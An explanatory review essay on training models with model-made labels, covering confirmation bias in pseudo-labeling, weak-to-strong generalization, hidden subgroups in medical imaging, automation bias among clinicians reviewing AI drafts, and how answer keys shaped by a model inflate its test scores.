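In self-training, a model labels new data and then trains on those labels. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) studied how this goes wrong. Their network first trained on a small set of correctly labelled photographs. It then predicted labels for the remaining photographs, trained on the full set, and updated its predicted labels after each pass through the data.

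When a predicted label is wrong, training on it makes the network more confident in the mistake, so it predicts the same wrong label more strongly on the next pass. The researchers call this confirmation bias. They found that the network became much more certain during training about the photographs it got wrong.

With 500 correct labels for a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the basic method, which also trains on model-made labels, had an error rate of 52.4%. Training on the correct labels alone gave 43.6% in a separate comparison with somewhat different settings, so the model-made labels may well have increased the error rate. With 4,000 correct labels, the basic method's error rate fell to 11.4%.

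Arazo and colleagues tried two remedies in the 500-label case. The first guaranteed at least 16 correct labels in each training batch of 100 photographs, which had previously contained only one on average. This reduced the error rate to 35.1%. The second, mixup, blends pairs of photographs and their labels, so a mixture of 70% cat and 30% dog gets a label in the same proportions. This makes the network less confident, and it reduced the error rate to 32.1%. Using both remedies reduced it to 13.7%.

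Mixup adds no information about the right answers, but it keeps early mistakes from becoming entrenched while the network learns from the correct labels. These results are limited to ten equally common categories, and the method pushed the network to predict each one equally often. That would be a bad assumption for a disease that appears on 2% of films.

### When training provably corrects wrong labels

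Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, proved that a successor can correct its teacher under certain conditions. They call two images neighbors if small alterations, such as shifting or cropping, could make them nearly identical. The proof requires that:

- the teacher mislabels less than a third of the images in any class;
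- within each class, any group of images up to the size of the teacher's largest set of mistakes has a neighborhood more than three times as large as the group;
- images from different classes are rarely neighbors.

Training must also penalize the successor for changing its answer when an image changes slightly. The guarantee is then

successor's error ≤ [2/(c − 1)] × teacher's error + [2c/(c − 1)] × μ

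μ is the share of images that a small alteration could move into another class. c measures how much neighborhoods expand, and is capped at 1 divided by the teacher's highest error rate on any class. If c is 9 and μ is close to zero, a teacher with an 8% error rate produces a successor with an error rate of at most 2%.

If the successor copies a group of wrong labels, then to be consistent it must also mislabel the neighboring examples, most of which the teacher labelled correctly. Its answers would then differ from more of the teacher's labels than if it had corrected the original group. Fitting the teacher's labels as closely as possible therefore leads the successor to correct the wrong ones.

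The teacher in the invented example meets the first condition, because it mislabels 20% of diseased images. But it fails the second if atypical cases are neighbors only of one another. The 160 atypical cases it missed would then have a neighborhood of 200 cases, only 1.25 times their number. The 40 typical cases it missed have a neighborhood of up to 800, or 20 times their number, so training can correct them.

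These conditions are hard to check because they apply to every image that could occur, not just those in the training set. Wei and colleagues illustrated them with computer-generated images. Lang and colleagues proved related results that allow for less consistent successors, and tested them on movie reviews. Their teacher was a crude rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and gave no label otherwise. The successor was a simple classifier that used a language model's representation of each review.

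The rule mislabelled 11% of the negative reviews it labelled and 33% of the positive ones. In the worst of five training runs, the successor corrected most of the mistakes on negative reviews, with an error of 4%, but on balance corrected none on positive reviews, where its error was 35%. The theory predicted this difference. The researchers used paraphrases to measure how closely the wrongly labelled reviews were connected to correctly labelled ones, and found a much weaker connection for positive reviews.

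Which errors get corrected also depends on the later model. A classifier that only counts words could match this teacher perfectly by learning "incredible" and "horrible", and would then correct none of its errors. Lang and colleagues conclude that a later model corrects its teacher when it can't fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on this work to explain how a successor can learn things its teacher couldn't. It attributes this to overlap examples, which contain both a pattern the teacher can use and one that only the successor can. For example, an X-ray might show both a typical and an atypical sign of a disease. The teacher labels the X-ray correctly because of the typical sign, and the successor can learn the atypical sign from the labeled X-ray. It may then recognize the disease on X-rays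 that show only the atypical sign. If the two signs never occur together, the successor can't learn the atypical sign this way.

### Why confidence filters remove hard cases first

Developers often discard labels when the model is unsure. This removes many mistakes, but it also removes unusual cases, because models tend to be less certain about them.

In the invented example, the successor's probabilities imply 95% confidence that typical cases are diseased, 80% confidence that atypical cases are healthy, and complete confidence about healthy images. Suppose the developer now keeps only the teacher-labeled images for which this confidence is at least 90%. Label accuracy rises from 98% to 99.6%, so the filter seems to have worked, but the only images it removed were the 200 atypical cases, leaving none in the training set.

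Whether this does harm depends on what those cases resemble. In Lang and colleagues' work, the later model did much better than guessing on reviews the teacher had left unlabelled, with error rates of 16% on negative reviews and 29% on positive ones. If atypical disease looks more like typical disease than like healthy tissue, removing the wrong labels from atypical cases could help the next model recognize them.

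Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, found that retraining a successor on the examples it is most confident about can improve its accuracy on the group it serves worst. One of their datasets shows waterbirds and landbirds, usually against a matching background. A teacher trained mostly on matching photographs labelled a more balanced set, and the successor learned from those labels. They then retrained the successor on only the photographs it was most confident about. Although this filter removed a disproportionate share of the mismatched photographs, accuracy on the worst-served group was 8.6 percentage points higher than after retraining on the full set.

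The likely reason is that the teacher had mislabelled many of the discarded photographs. The successor had also learned from large image collections, so it already had features that could tell birds apart on any background. A model would have no such advantage with a rare form of disease that was absent from its earlier training.

Another approach is to train a separate network to predict which labels are right. *Trust Functions* (2026) does this using the teacher's internal values, and keeps only the labels that the network rates as trustworthy. This could filter out some mistakes that the teacher makes with confidence, but only if the network can detect them.

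### Weak-to-strong generalization

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves. They used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They called the result weak-to-strong generalization if the larger model outperformed the small one.

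To measure success, they also trained the larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

PGR = (successor − teacher)/(ceiling − teacher)

In one image experiment, a successor trained on its teacher's labels reached 64.2% accuracy, compared with 56.6% for the teacher and 74.9% for a successor trained on correct labels. It therefore closed 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap, so its "performance gap recovered" (PGR) was about 42%.

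When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap between its supervisor's performance and its own performance when trained on correct labels. On preference modeling, it recovered only about 10%. The second result is more worrying for anyone who wants models to supervise other models, because Constitutional AI used a preference model to supply the reward.

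The successors also copied some of their teachers' mistakes. They often agreed with the teacher on more examples than the teacher got right. If a teacher is right on 70% of examples and its successor agrees with it on 80%, they must give the same wrong answer on at least 10% of examples.

When the gap between the models was large, the successor's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the teacher's errors. On language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points. But finding that peak required correct labels. Stopping when the successor best matched the teacher's labels gave only about a third of that gain.

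Burns and colleagues had more success with a change to the training objective that rewarded the successor for confident predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest successor, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, and the successor copied fewer mistakes. Confidence had reinforced the errors of Arazo and colleagues' network, but it helped here, probably because GPT-4 had already learned a great deal about the tasks before it was trained on the teacher's labels, so its confident disagreements were often right.

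Larger successors copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones did, but Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold when the teachers are people. A large model is unlikely to have learned how a small model makes mistakes, but its training data is full of human writing, including human errors. Human mistakes could therefore be much easier for future models to imitate.

Performance gap recovered (PGR) doesn't show which cases account for the improvement. Suppose a teacher correctly labels 80% of the 800 typical cases and 20% of the 200 atypical ones, or 680 in all. A successor that learns the teacher's majority label for each type gets all 800 typical cases right and all 200 atypical ones wrong. If the ceiling is 1,000, the PGR is 120/320, or 37.5%, even though the successor gets wrong all 40 atypical cases that its teacher got right.

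### What newer work adds

More labels from the same teacher don't always help. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes three explanations for how successors beat their teachers: they can represent more, their training discourages complicated patterns more strongly, or training stops before they learn the teacher's errors. The last explanation implies that a successor with enough labels and training will copy its teacher. The paper cites experiments by Busbridge and colleagues in which increasing the number of teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the gain, even when the successor was much larger than the teacher.

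More varied data can also reduce the gain. Liu and colleagues found that the gain depends on how closely the examples the teacher labels resemble the ones it learned from. In their theory, the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference between the minority group's shares in the two sets. They saw a similar pattern in four image collections, where adding minority cases to the unlabelled set increased the gain if the teacher had learned from balanced data but reduced it if that data was unbalanced. A hospital that collects more films from underrepresented patients, then has a biased teacher label them, could therefore lose some of the benefit.

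Accuracy is also a poor guide to choosing a teacher. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyzed successors for which training on a blend of labels gives the same result as blending separately trained successors. Simple classifiers built on fixed features can work this way. In the simplest case, the teacher's error splits into a part p that the successor can represent and a part q that it can't:

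teacher's squared error = ‖p‖² + ‖q‖²

successor's squared error = A + ‖p‖²

A is the error that the successor would have even with correct labels. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the successor's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This could happen if the teacher's error had components of 4 and 1 and A were 2. The successor's error would then be 6 if it could represent only the larger component and 3 if it could represent only the smaller one. This resembles the invented example, in which the successor did best when it couldn't distinguish the cases that its teacher usually missed.

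Even unlimited unlabelled data may not show a developer which teacher to favour. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the developer would see the same images and teacher labels, but the best blend gives the first teacher five-eighths of the weight in one and three-eighths in the other. The developer needs some correct labels to tell the situations apart. The number needed can be modest because it depends on the differences among the teachers, not on the size of the successor's representation. The theory doesn't cover retraining a whole network, but it fits Goel and colleagues' experimental finding that successors gain more from teachers that are unlike them.

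### Hidden subgroups in medical images

The atypical cases in the invented example have real counterparts. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines groups of patients that the labels don't identify and for whom a model performs poorly. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumor, and a model with a good average score can still fail on one of them.

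The most worrying example is a model that detects pneumothorax. Doctors often treat it with a drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. The model had an AUROC of 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients who were already receiving treatment. The model did worse on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on a diagnosis.

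The study tested single models and didn't train successors on their labels. But a successor could learn to recognize a chest drain. If the teacher missed most untreated cases, the successor could learn that a lung without a drain has no pneumothorax.

A model's poor performance on a subgroup doesn't always cause its successor to miss that subgroup entirely. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined a hip-fracture model with a sensitivity of 98.1% overall and 90.0% for subtle fractures. Subtle fractures made up only 6% of the total but nearly a third of the misses. The model still labelled most of them correctly, so a successor that learned the majority label for subtle fractures would find them all. The danger is greatest when a teacher is wrong more often than right on cases that a successor can tell apart from others.

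Labels can also be worse for some subgroups than for others. In a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", only 60% of films with degenerative joint disease were labelled abnormal, compared with 92% of films with fractures. A model trained on these labels had an AUROC of 0.76 for degenerative disease and 0.91 overall. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, warns that indirect labels make hidden subgroups a bigger problem, and that such failures are often found only when someone tests each subgroup separately.

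Comparing results by age, sex, scanner or any other recorded attribute can help find these subgroups, but the attributes overlap, so a difference between two groups may have another cause. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* accounted for breast density, race and age in mammogram results and found that architectural distortion, in which breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, still raised the risk of a missed abnormality.

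Hospital records may not contain the attribute that matters. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the most readily available information doesn't always match how models fail. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the drain problem because a radiologist looked through the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain.

They also tried to find subgroups automatically by grouping images with similar internal values in the network. This worked well for pneumothorax, where only 17% of the images in the high-error group showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group. It didn't clearly separate the subgroups in the bone and joint X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that networks are trained to ignore irrelevant differences, such as how a machine processed an image. If one of those differences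 causes errors, the affected images may have internal values similar to those of other images, so grouping may not reveal the problem.

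## What human review of model-made labels catches

People usually defend model-made labels by saying that an expert checks them before a later model learns from them. In practice, the expert starts from the model's proposed label rather than a blank image. In *Improving assessment of lesions in longitudinal CT scans*, for example, software outlines tumors that have spread, and a radiologist can accept the outline, correct it, or dismiss it and draw a new one.

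Editing a model's marks is faster than drawing them, but the reviewer sees the model's answer before forming their own. This can lead to automation bias, the tendency to favor an automated system's suggestions even when other evidence contradicts them. A reviewer may approve a mark that shouldn't be there or fail to look for a lesion the model left unmarked. People also rely too much on advice from other people. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment in which wrong advice made doctors less accurate to a similar extent whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

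There is little direct evidence on how often label reviewers approve mistakes. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (2026) describes a system for labelling diabetic eye damage. It warns that clinicians may anchor on a confident but wrong proposed label, and leaves measuring how often this happens to future work. The best evidence comes from experiments in which doctors read images with AI help, because these doctors must also decide whether to keep a model's answer.

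### False marks and wrong categories

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each one a BI-RADS category, a standard grade that helps determine the patient's next steps. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

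Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggested category was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. If the suggestions had been draft labels, even the most experienced group would have failed to correct more than half of the wrong ones.

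The experiment probably exaggerates the problem. As Sánchez points out, the AI was simulated, its error rate of 12 in 40 was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Every reading also came with a suggestion, so the study can't show how the radiologists would have done alone. Correct suggestions may have improved their readings, which would explain some of the gap between the two sets of figures.

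In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in weakened arteries. They read each scan once with a commercial AI and once without it, at least four weeks apart. Half the scans contained at least one false AI mark.

The three least experienced readers, trainees with a year or less in brain imaging, rated the falsely marked arteries "certainly" free of an aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. They recommended a follow-up MRI 9 times without the AI and 21 times with it. The three most experienced readers gave the "certainly" free rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

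The AI also helped the nine readers overall, raising their sensitivity from 0.88 to 0.97 and cutting their average reading time from 179 seconds to 136. Among the least experienced readers, sensitivity rose from 0.69 to 1.00 and specificity fell from 0.81 to 0.66, though the fall could be due to chance in a study this small. If trainees had been labelling these scans for a training set, the AI would have helped them find many aneurysms they would otherwise have missed, but it might also have led them to label some that didn't exist.

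Some readers also had a reason to keep a mark they doubted. Two told the researchers that the legal risk would make them feel compelled to follow up an AI finding even if they didn't believe it. A person checking labels for a developer doesn't face that pressure, but radiologists do when they write reports, and many training labels come from such reports.

### Omissions

Omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch than false marks, because nothing shows the reviewer where to look. Many of the readers in the aneurysm study also assumed that the software's makers had tuned it to miss very little.

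Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested both kinds of error on 10 breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 sets of mammograms without AI, then reassessed them with AI six weeks later. On the 14 cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. On the 14 cancer-free cases the AI had wrongly marked, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

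The second result is surprising, because false marks would seem likely to cause more false alarms. The AI displayed a suspicion score with each mark, and low scores may have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram that six of the ten readers wrongly marked without the AI. Only two did so with the AI, which had also marked it but gave scores of 35 and 10 out of 100.

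Both changes would also occur if the readers had become less willing to recall women in the second round, which always included the AI. Eye tracking provides some evidence that attention played a part. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers fixed their gaze on slightly fewer spots per second than before (0.44, down from 0.47).

Labels made by a model could leave a training set with many omissions. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025) had seven radiologists draw boxes around fractures on 336 X-ray images of children with brittle bone disease. The radiologists worked alone first and then, eight weeks later, with an AI that wasn't specifically trained on such patients. The AI missed 80 of the 206 fractures, while the radiologists working alone missed about 41 on average.

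Even so, the weaker AI improved the radiologists' accuracy on whether an examination showed any fracture from 83.4% to 90.7%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. But a developer training a model to locate fractures needs the boxes, and the AI's effect on those was mixed. With the AI, the average radiologist drew 22 fewer false boxes but also found about 6 fewer real fractures.

The losses were concentrated among fractures that the AI had missed. When radiologists added a box that matched one of the AI's, they were right 89% of the time. When they dropped a box that the AI hadn't drawn, they were right only 54% of the time. The average radiologist dropped about 16 of the 80 real fractures that the AI had missed. Some of this was ordinary inconsistency, since they also dropped about 9 of the 126 that the AI had marked, but they were much more likely to drop a fracture if the AI had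 missed it. A later model most needs the labels for those missed fractures if it is to correct the AI's errors.

Tools that speed up review may do little to catch what a model misses. The eye-labelling system in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* lets reviewers delete a wrong box with a keyboard shortcut and sends flagged cases to two clinicians. Both measures help with doubtful boxes, but if the model draws no box around a lesion, the reviewer has nothing to delete and the case may never be flagged.

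### When edited labels are better than expert labels

*Accelerating voxelwise annotation of cross-sectional imaging through AI collaborative labeling* (Dreizin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides the strongest evidence in favor of review. The study used CT scans of 57 injured patients with bleeding in the chest, abdomen or pelvis. A radiologist outlined the blood from scratch and, in separate sessions at least two weeks apart, edited outlines drawn by an AI or by a medical student. Another radiologist, who didn't know how each outline was made, graded them all from 1 to 9.

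| How the outline was made | Average grade | Expert's median time |
|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 6.3 | None |
| Student, then expert edits | 7.7 | 193 seconds |
| Expert from nothing | 7.8 | 602 seconds |
| AI alone | 7.8 | None |
| AI, then expert edits | 8.4 | 69 seconds |

Editing the AI's outlines was 8.7 times faster than drawing them from scratch and produced better grades. For bleeding in the chest, where the AI had learned from only 77 scans, editing raised the average grade from 7.3 to 8.5, so the expert was clearly doing more than approving the AI's outlines. For bleeding in the pelvis, the AI's outlines already averaged 8.5, and editing did not change that average.

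Labels drawn without AI may not always be safer, because experts get tired and overlook things. Dreizin and colleagues show three earlier scans in which a model trained on an expert's outlines got an area right where the expert had made a mistake, such as leaving out a small pool of blood. Starting from a good model-made draft may protect against such errors.

The advantage over expert outlines is less certain than it appears from the overall grades. When each bleeding site was analyzed separately, the advantage was statistically significant only in the abdomen, where the grades were 8.3 and 7.4. The study also involved only one hospital, one expert editor and one grader. All the patients were known to be bleeding, so the editor never had to reject an outline in a healthy patient.

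Dreizin and colleagues argue that higher grades for edited labels "empirically exclude detrimental automation bias". This claim is too strong, because the grader was judging finished outlines and could be swayed by a plausible one. If the AI, the editor and the grader all overlooked the same pool of blood, the outline would still get a high grade. The grader did notice some omissions, including blood missing from an outline of the pelvis, but blamed the AI for that outline when the expert had drawn it. The study also graded how the outlines looked, and didn't test whether using them as training data produced a better model or led to better care.

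Its results are still compatible with those of Dratsch and colleagues. The AI's drafts were about as good as the expert's own, and many of their faults were visible, such as an outline of blood that included part of the bladder wall. Review is most likely to work under those conditions. It is a weaker safeguard when a draft looks reasonable but has the wrong category, or when it leaves out a whole lesion.

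### Why agreement means less after AI help

Experts often disagree when they label images without AI, so a developer may welcome a tool that makes the experts' labels more consistent. In the fracture study, average agreement between radiologists on whole examinations, measured by kappa, rose from 0.52 without AI to 0.74 with it. *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (2025) found that when physicians edited an AI's drafts, their outlines agreed more closely with one another's and with their own earlier ones. It also warns of automation bias.

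Agreement between readers is evidence of truth only to the extent that they could have made different mistakes. Suppose three readers label the same images "disease" or "no disease", and each is wrong on 10% of them, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two readers err or if all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The panel is therefore wrong on 2.8% of images. Now suppose the readers have an AI that is wrong on 10% of images. They make no mistakes of their own, but each follows the AI half the time when it is wrong, so each reader is wrong on only 5% of images. The panel is also wrong on 5%, because three readers who each have an even chance of following a wrong AI will produce a wrong majority half the time.

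| | Independent readers | Readers who follow the AI |
|---|---|---|
| One reader is wrong | 10% | 5% |
| Two readers agree | 82% | 95% |
| Majority of three is wrong | 2.8% | 5% |
| All three are wrong | 0.1% | 1.25% |
| Majority of five is wrong | 0.9% | 5% |

The AI has made each reader more accurate and made the readers agree more often, but it has made the panel's verdict worse. Unanimous mistakes are more than 12 times as common, and adding two more readers doesn't help. A panel would still be useful if the readers followed the AI less than half the time. If they followed it 30% of the time, each would be wrong on 3% of images and the majority on about 2.2%. At 70%, the panel would be worse than a single reader, with the majority wrong on 7.8% of images and each reader wrong on 7%.

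Independent disagreement can be valuable, as Pauling and colleagues' data show. In the first round, before the radiologists had seen the AI's output, at least five of the seven contradicted it in 86 instances. They were right in 76 of these; the AI had missed a fracture in 52 and raised a false alarm in 24. A developer who collects labels only after showing readers the AI's output may lose some of these warnings, and the higher agreement will look like an improvement. In this study, accuracy on whole examinations did rise along with agreement, but the researchers could tell only because they had a separate reference standard. On individual fractures, agreement and the number of missed fractures both rose.

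In *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging* (2026), three people corrected an AI's outlines of lesions on 16 images of the retina, and 90% of the lesions in the corrected versions came directly from the AI. The paper plausibly attributes the high agreement between annotators to the quality of the AI's outlines. But one annotator added 20 hemorrhages, roughly doubling the AI's count, while the other two added one between them. The paper treats this as the first annotator's bias, since the same person had also marked more hemorrhages without AI. The counts alone can't rule out that the other two accepted the AI's omissions.

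*ESR Essentials* (Chupetlovska, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2025), a guide to outlining structures on medical images, suggests a way to notice when reviewers may be correcting less than they should. A developer can track how closely each corrected outline overlaps with the AI's draft and how long the correction took. If the overlap rises and the time falls while the model stays the same, reviewers may be missing errors or letting them through. A run of easier scans would produce the same pattern, so it justifies investigation but doesn't prove a problem.

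Weighting labels by reviewers' stated confidence doesn't solve this either, because it can give the AI's judgment more influence. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents gave their reasons for revising their answers after seeing an AI's output. When they changed their confidence but not the category, the main reason was that they trusted the AI over their own first judgment.

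### Whether explanations help reviewers

A heat map might help a reviewer notice that a model relied on the wrong part of an image. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can use explanations this way. In one task, 50 people recruited online saw photographs of birds with a model's predictions and Grad-CAM heat maps, but not the names of the species. They believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones.

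In a second task, participants saw heat maps for four possible species and had to pick the right species. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the model's prediction was correct, but only 26.4% when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The maps were therefore least useful when the model was wrong, which is when a reviewer would most need them. But no group judged the predictions without explanations, so the experiment doesn't show that the maps made people more trusting. The participants also weren't bird experts, whereas a radiologist can compare a heat map with what they know about anatomy.

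Newer evidence from radiologists is more encouraging. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports on a 2026 study by Pesapane and colleagues. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with AI, and finally with AI and Grad-CAM heat maps. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the altered advice before deciding, they followed it in 36.1% of cases without heat maps and 17.8% with them. If three such readers decided independently whether to follow wrong advice, a majority would follow it in about 30% of those cases without heat maps and 8% with them.

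The true benefit of the heat maps may be smaller, because the radiologists always saw them last, when viewing the same mammograms for the third time. The errors were also artificial. If the researchers changed the recommendation but not the heat map, the map could have contradicted the false advice. A heat map is less likely to contradict a mistake that a real classifier makes.

Forming an opinion first made little difference. In other cases, the radiologists saw the altered advice only after making an initial judgment, and they still revised a correct answer toward the wrong one 33.9% of the time without heat maps. This arrangement does let a developer who saves the first answer check what the reader thought before seeing the AI's advice.

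*Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (2022) also found a benefit, but with only four radiologists. According to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a news report from the Radiological Society of North America, the interface that Dratsch and colleagues used could also display a heat map. Wrong suggestions still misled many of the radiologists, but the study had no comparison group to show whether the maps helped. Heat maps probably help experts reject some wrong labels, but even in the most favorable study, readers with heat maps followed wrong advice about one time in six.

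### Checking what a language model writes

Reviewing rationales and critiques may be harder than reviewing masks. Sánchez suggests that a doctor can easily check a mark on an image by looking at that spot, while checking a written diagnosis takes much of the same reasoning as making one. No study in the review tested this directly, but two trials are consistent with it.

In one trial, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. The researchers planted serious errors in the advice that some of the physicians received on three of the cases. Those physicians reasoned less accurately than the ones who received the original advice. Training didn't prevent the errors from misleading physicians, but the trial doesn't show whether it reduced the effect, because all the participants had been trained.

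The other trial, by Goh and colleagues, shows that people can also fail to use good advice. Physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on difficult written cases, compared with 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial used an older model and didn't establish why the physicians gained so little. A reviewer who rejects correct reasoning would make a training set worse, and counting the labels the reviewer changed wouldn't reveal the harm.

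A reviewer can also answer one question about a case correctly and still be misled on the next. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), radiology residents assessed breast images alongside wrong risk estimates from a language model. In 19.4% of the cases they categorized correctly, they changed the patient's care plan to match the estimate. The reverse, a wrong category with the right plan, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. Checking that reviewers agree on what an image shows would therefore miss some of the model's influence on what they recommend.

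These experiments concern medical advice, so they are only indirect evidence of how well people review a model's critique of an essay or code. People can evidently catch some bad critiques. Bai and colleagues did so when they read a sample of their model's criticisms, but reading a sample doesn't reveal how many convincing mistakes they accepted.

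## Testing a model against labels that a model helped make

Labels that a model drafts and a person approves can end up in a test set as well as a training set. In a test set, they serve as the answer key, so any mistakes in them affect the score of every model that developers test with it. These mistakes usually raise the score of a model that makes the same mistakes and lower the score of one that makes different mistakes.

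### How an imperfect answer key changes a score

Apparent sensitivity is the share of the reference standard's positive cases that the model also flags. It matches true sensitivity if the reference standard is perfect. Otherwise it also depends on how common the disease is and how much the two sets of errors overlap:

apparent sensitivity = [p(SₘSᵣ + c₁) + (1 − p)((1 − Tₘ)(1 − Tᵣ) + c₀)] / [pSᵣ + (1 − p)(1 − Tᵣ)]

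Here p is the prevalence of the disease, Sₘ and Sᵣ are the sensitivities of the model and the reference standard, and Tₘ and Tᵣ are their specificities. The covariance c₁ measures how much more often both flag a diseased case than they would if their errors were unrelated, and c₀ measures the same for healthy cases. The numerator is the share of all cases that both flag, and the denominator is the share that the reference standard flags.

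Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 films show a disease, and the model and the reference standard each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. The reference standard correctly flags 800 diseased films and wrongly flags 180 healthy ones, 980 in total. If the reference standard's errors are independent of the model's, the model flags 640 of the 800 diseased films and only about 4 of the 180 healthy ones. Its apparent sensitivity is 644/980, or about 66%.

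If the errors are identical, the model flags all 980 and scores 100%. The covariances are then at their maximum of 0.80 − 0.80² = 0.16 for diseased films and 0.02 − 0.02² = 0.0196 for healthy ones. At half those values, the model flags 720 of the diseased films among the 980 and about 92 of the healthy ones, and scores 83%. Its true sensitivity is 80% in all three cases.

Even a perfect model would score only 82% on this test, because it would flag the 800 diseased films and reject the 180 healthy ones. A developer comparing it with the model that shares half its errors with the key would see scores of 82% and 83%, and might well choose the higher-scoring model, which misses a fifth of the diseased films.

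When a model's errors are independent of the reference standard's, its apparent sensitivity falls as the disease becomes rarer, from 78% at a prevalence of 50% to 37% at a prevalence of 2%. At 2%, the reference standard flags 160 diseased films and 196 healthy ones, so most of its positives are wrong.

A developer can't work out the covariances from the test results alone. The films fall into four groups: those both flag, those neither flags, and two groups that only one of the two flags. Because the four counts must add up to the total, only three of them are independent, but the formula has seven unknowns. Statistical corrections therefore need assumptions or evidence from elsewhere.

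### When the model helps write the key

Incorporation bias occurs when a test helps define the correct answers it is scored against. A reviewer who sees the model's output can introduce this bias without intending to copy the model's answers into the answer key.

Suppose a radiologist who would make no mistakes alone labels the same 10,000 films while seeing the model's output, and follows the model half the time when it is wrong. The radiologist then misses 100 of the 200 diseased films that the model missed and accepts 90 of its 180 false alarms. The resulting labels include 990 positives, of which the model flagged 890, so the model's apparent sensitivity is 90%.

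This key is more accurate than the earlier one, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, yet it overstates the model's score by 10 percentage points. A key of the same quality whose errors were independent of the model's would have given the model a score of 73%. So a developer can't judge a test by the accuracy of its key alone.

A model can also influence the labels indirectly. Somani and Prasad, for example, checked heat maps against outlines that SAM2 generated starting from points in those same maps.

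People who write an answer key without seeing any model's output can still make the same errors as a model if they also labelled its training data. Duggan and colleagues avoided this overlap. Another study had trained models on 434 of their 1,100 films, but used labels from different radiologists. Those models could not have learned the personal habits of the radiologists on Duggan and colleagues' panels, though they could still have learned errors that radiologists commonly make.

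### Rechecking only the disagreements

Expert time is scarce, so researchers sometimes accept every answer on which the model and the first reference standard agree, and recheck only the rest. This is called discrepant analysis. Langius-Wiffen and colleagues used it in their study of clots in the lung's arteries.

Rechecking only the cases where the model and the reference standard disagree can raise the model's apparent sensitivity or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. If a recheck confirms the reference label, the score stays the same. If it confirms the model's label, the model gains a correct detection when only the model had flagged the case, and has a miss removed when only the reference standard had. Cases that both got wrong are not rechecked, so they stay wrong in the key and count as correct answers for the model.

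The table applies this to the earlier example, with a prevalence of 10% and rechecks that are always right.

| Errors of model and reference standard | Diseased films both miss | Disagreements to recheck | Apparent sensitivity before rechecks | Apparent sensitivity after rechecks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40 | 673 | 66% | 83% |
| Half the maximum covariance | 120 | 336 | 83% | 92% |
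| Identical | 200 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Discrepant analysis works fairly well when the errors are independent, since 83% is much closer to the true 80% than 66% is. With half-shared errors, it turns an overestimate of 3 points into one of 12. There are also fewer disagreements to recheck as the errors become more alike, so the procedure may take the least work when it is least reliable.

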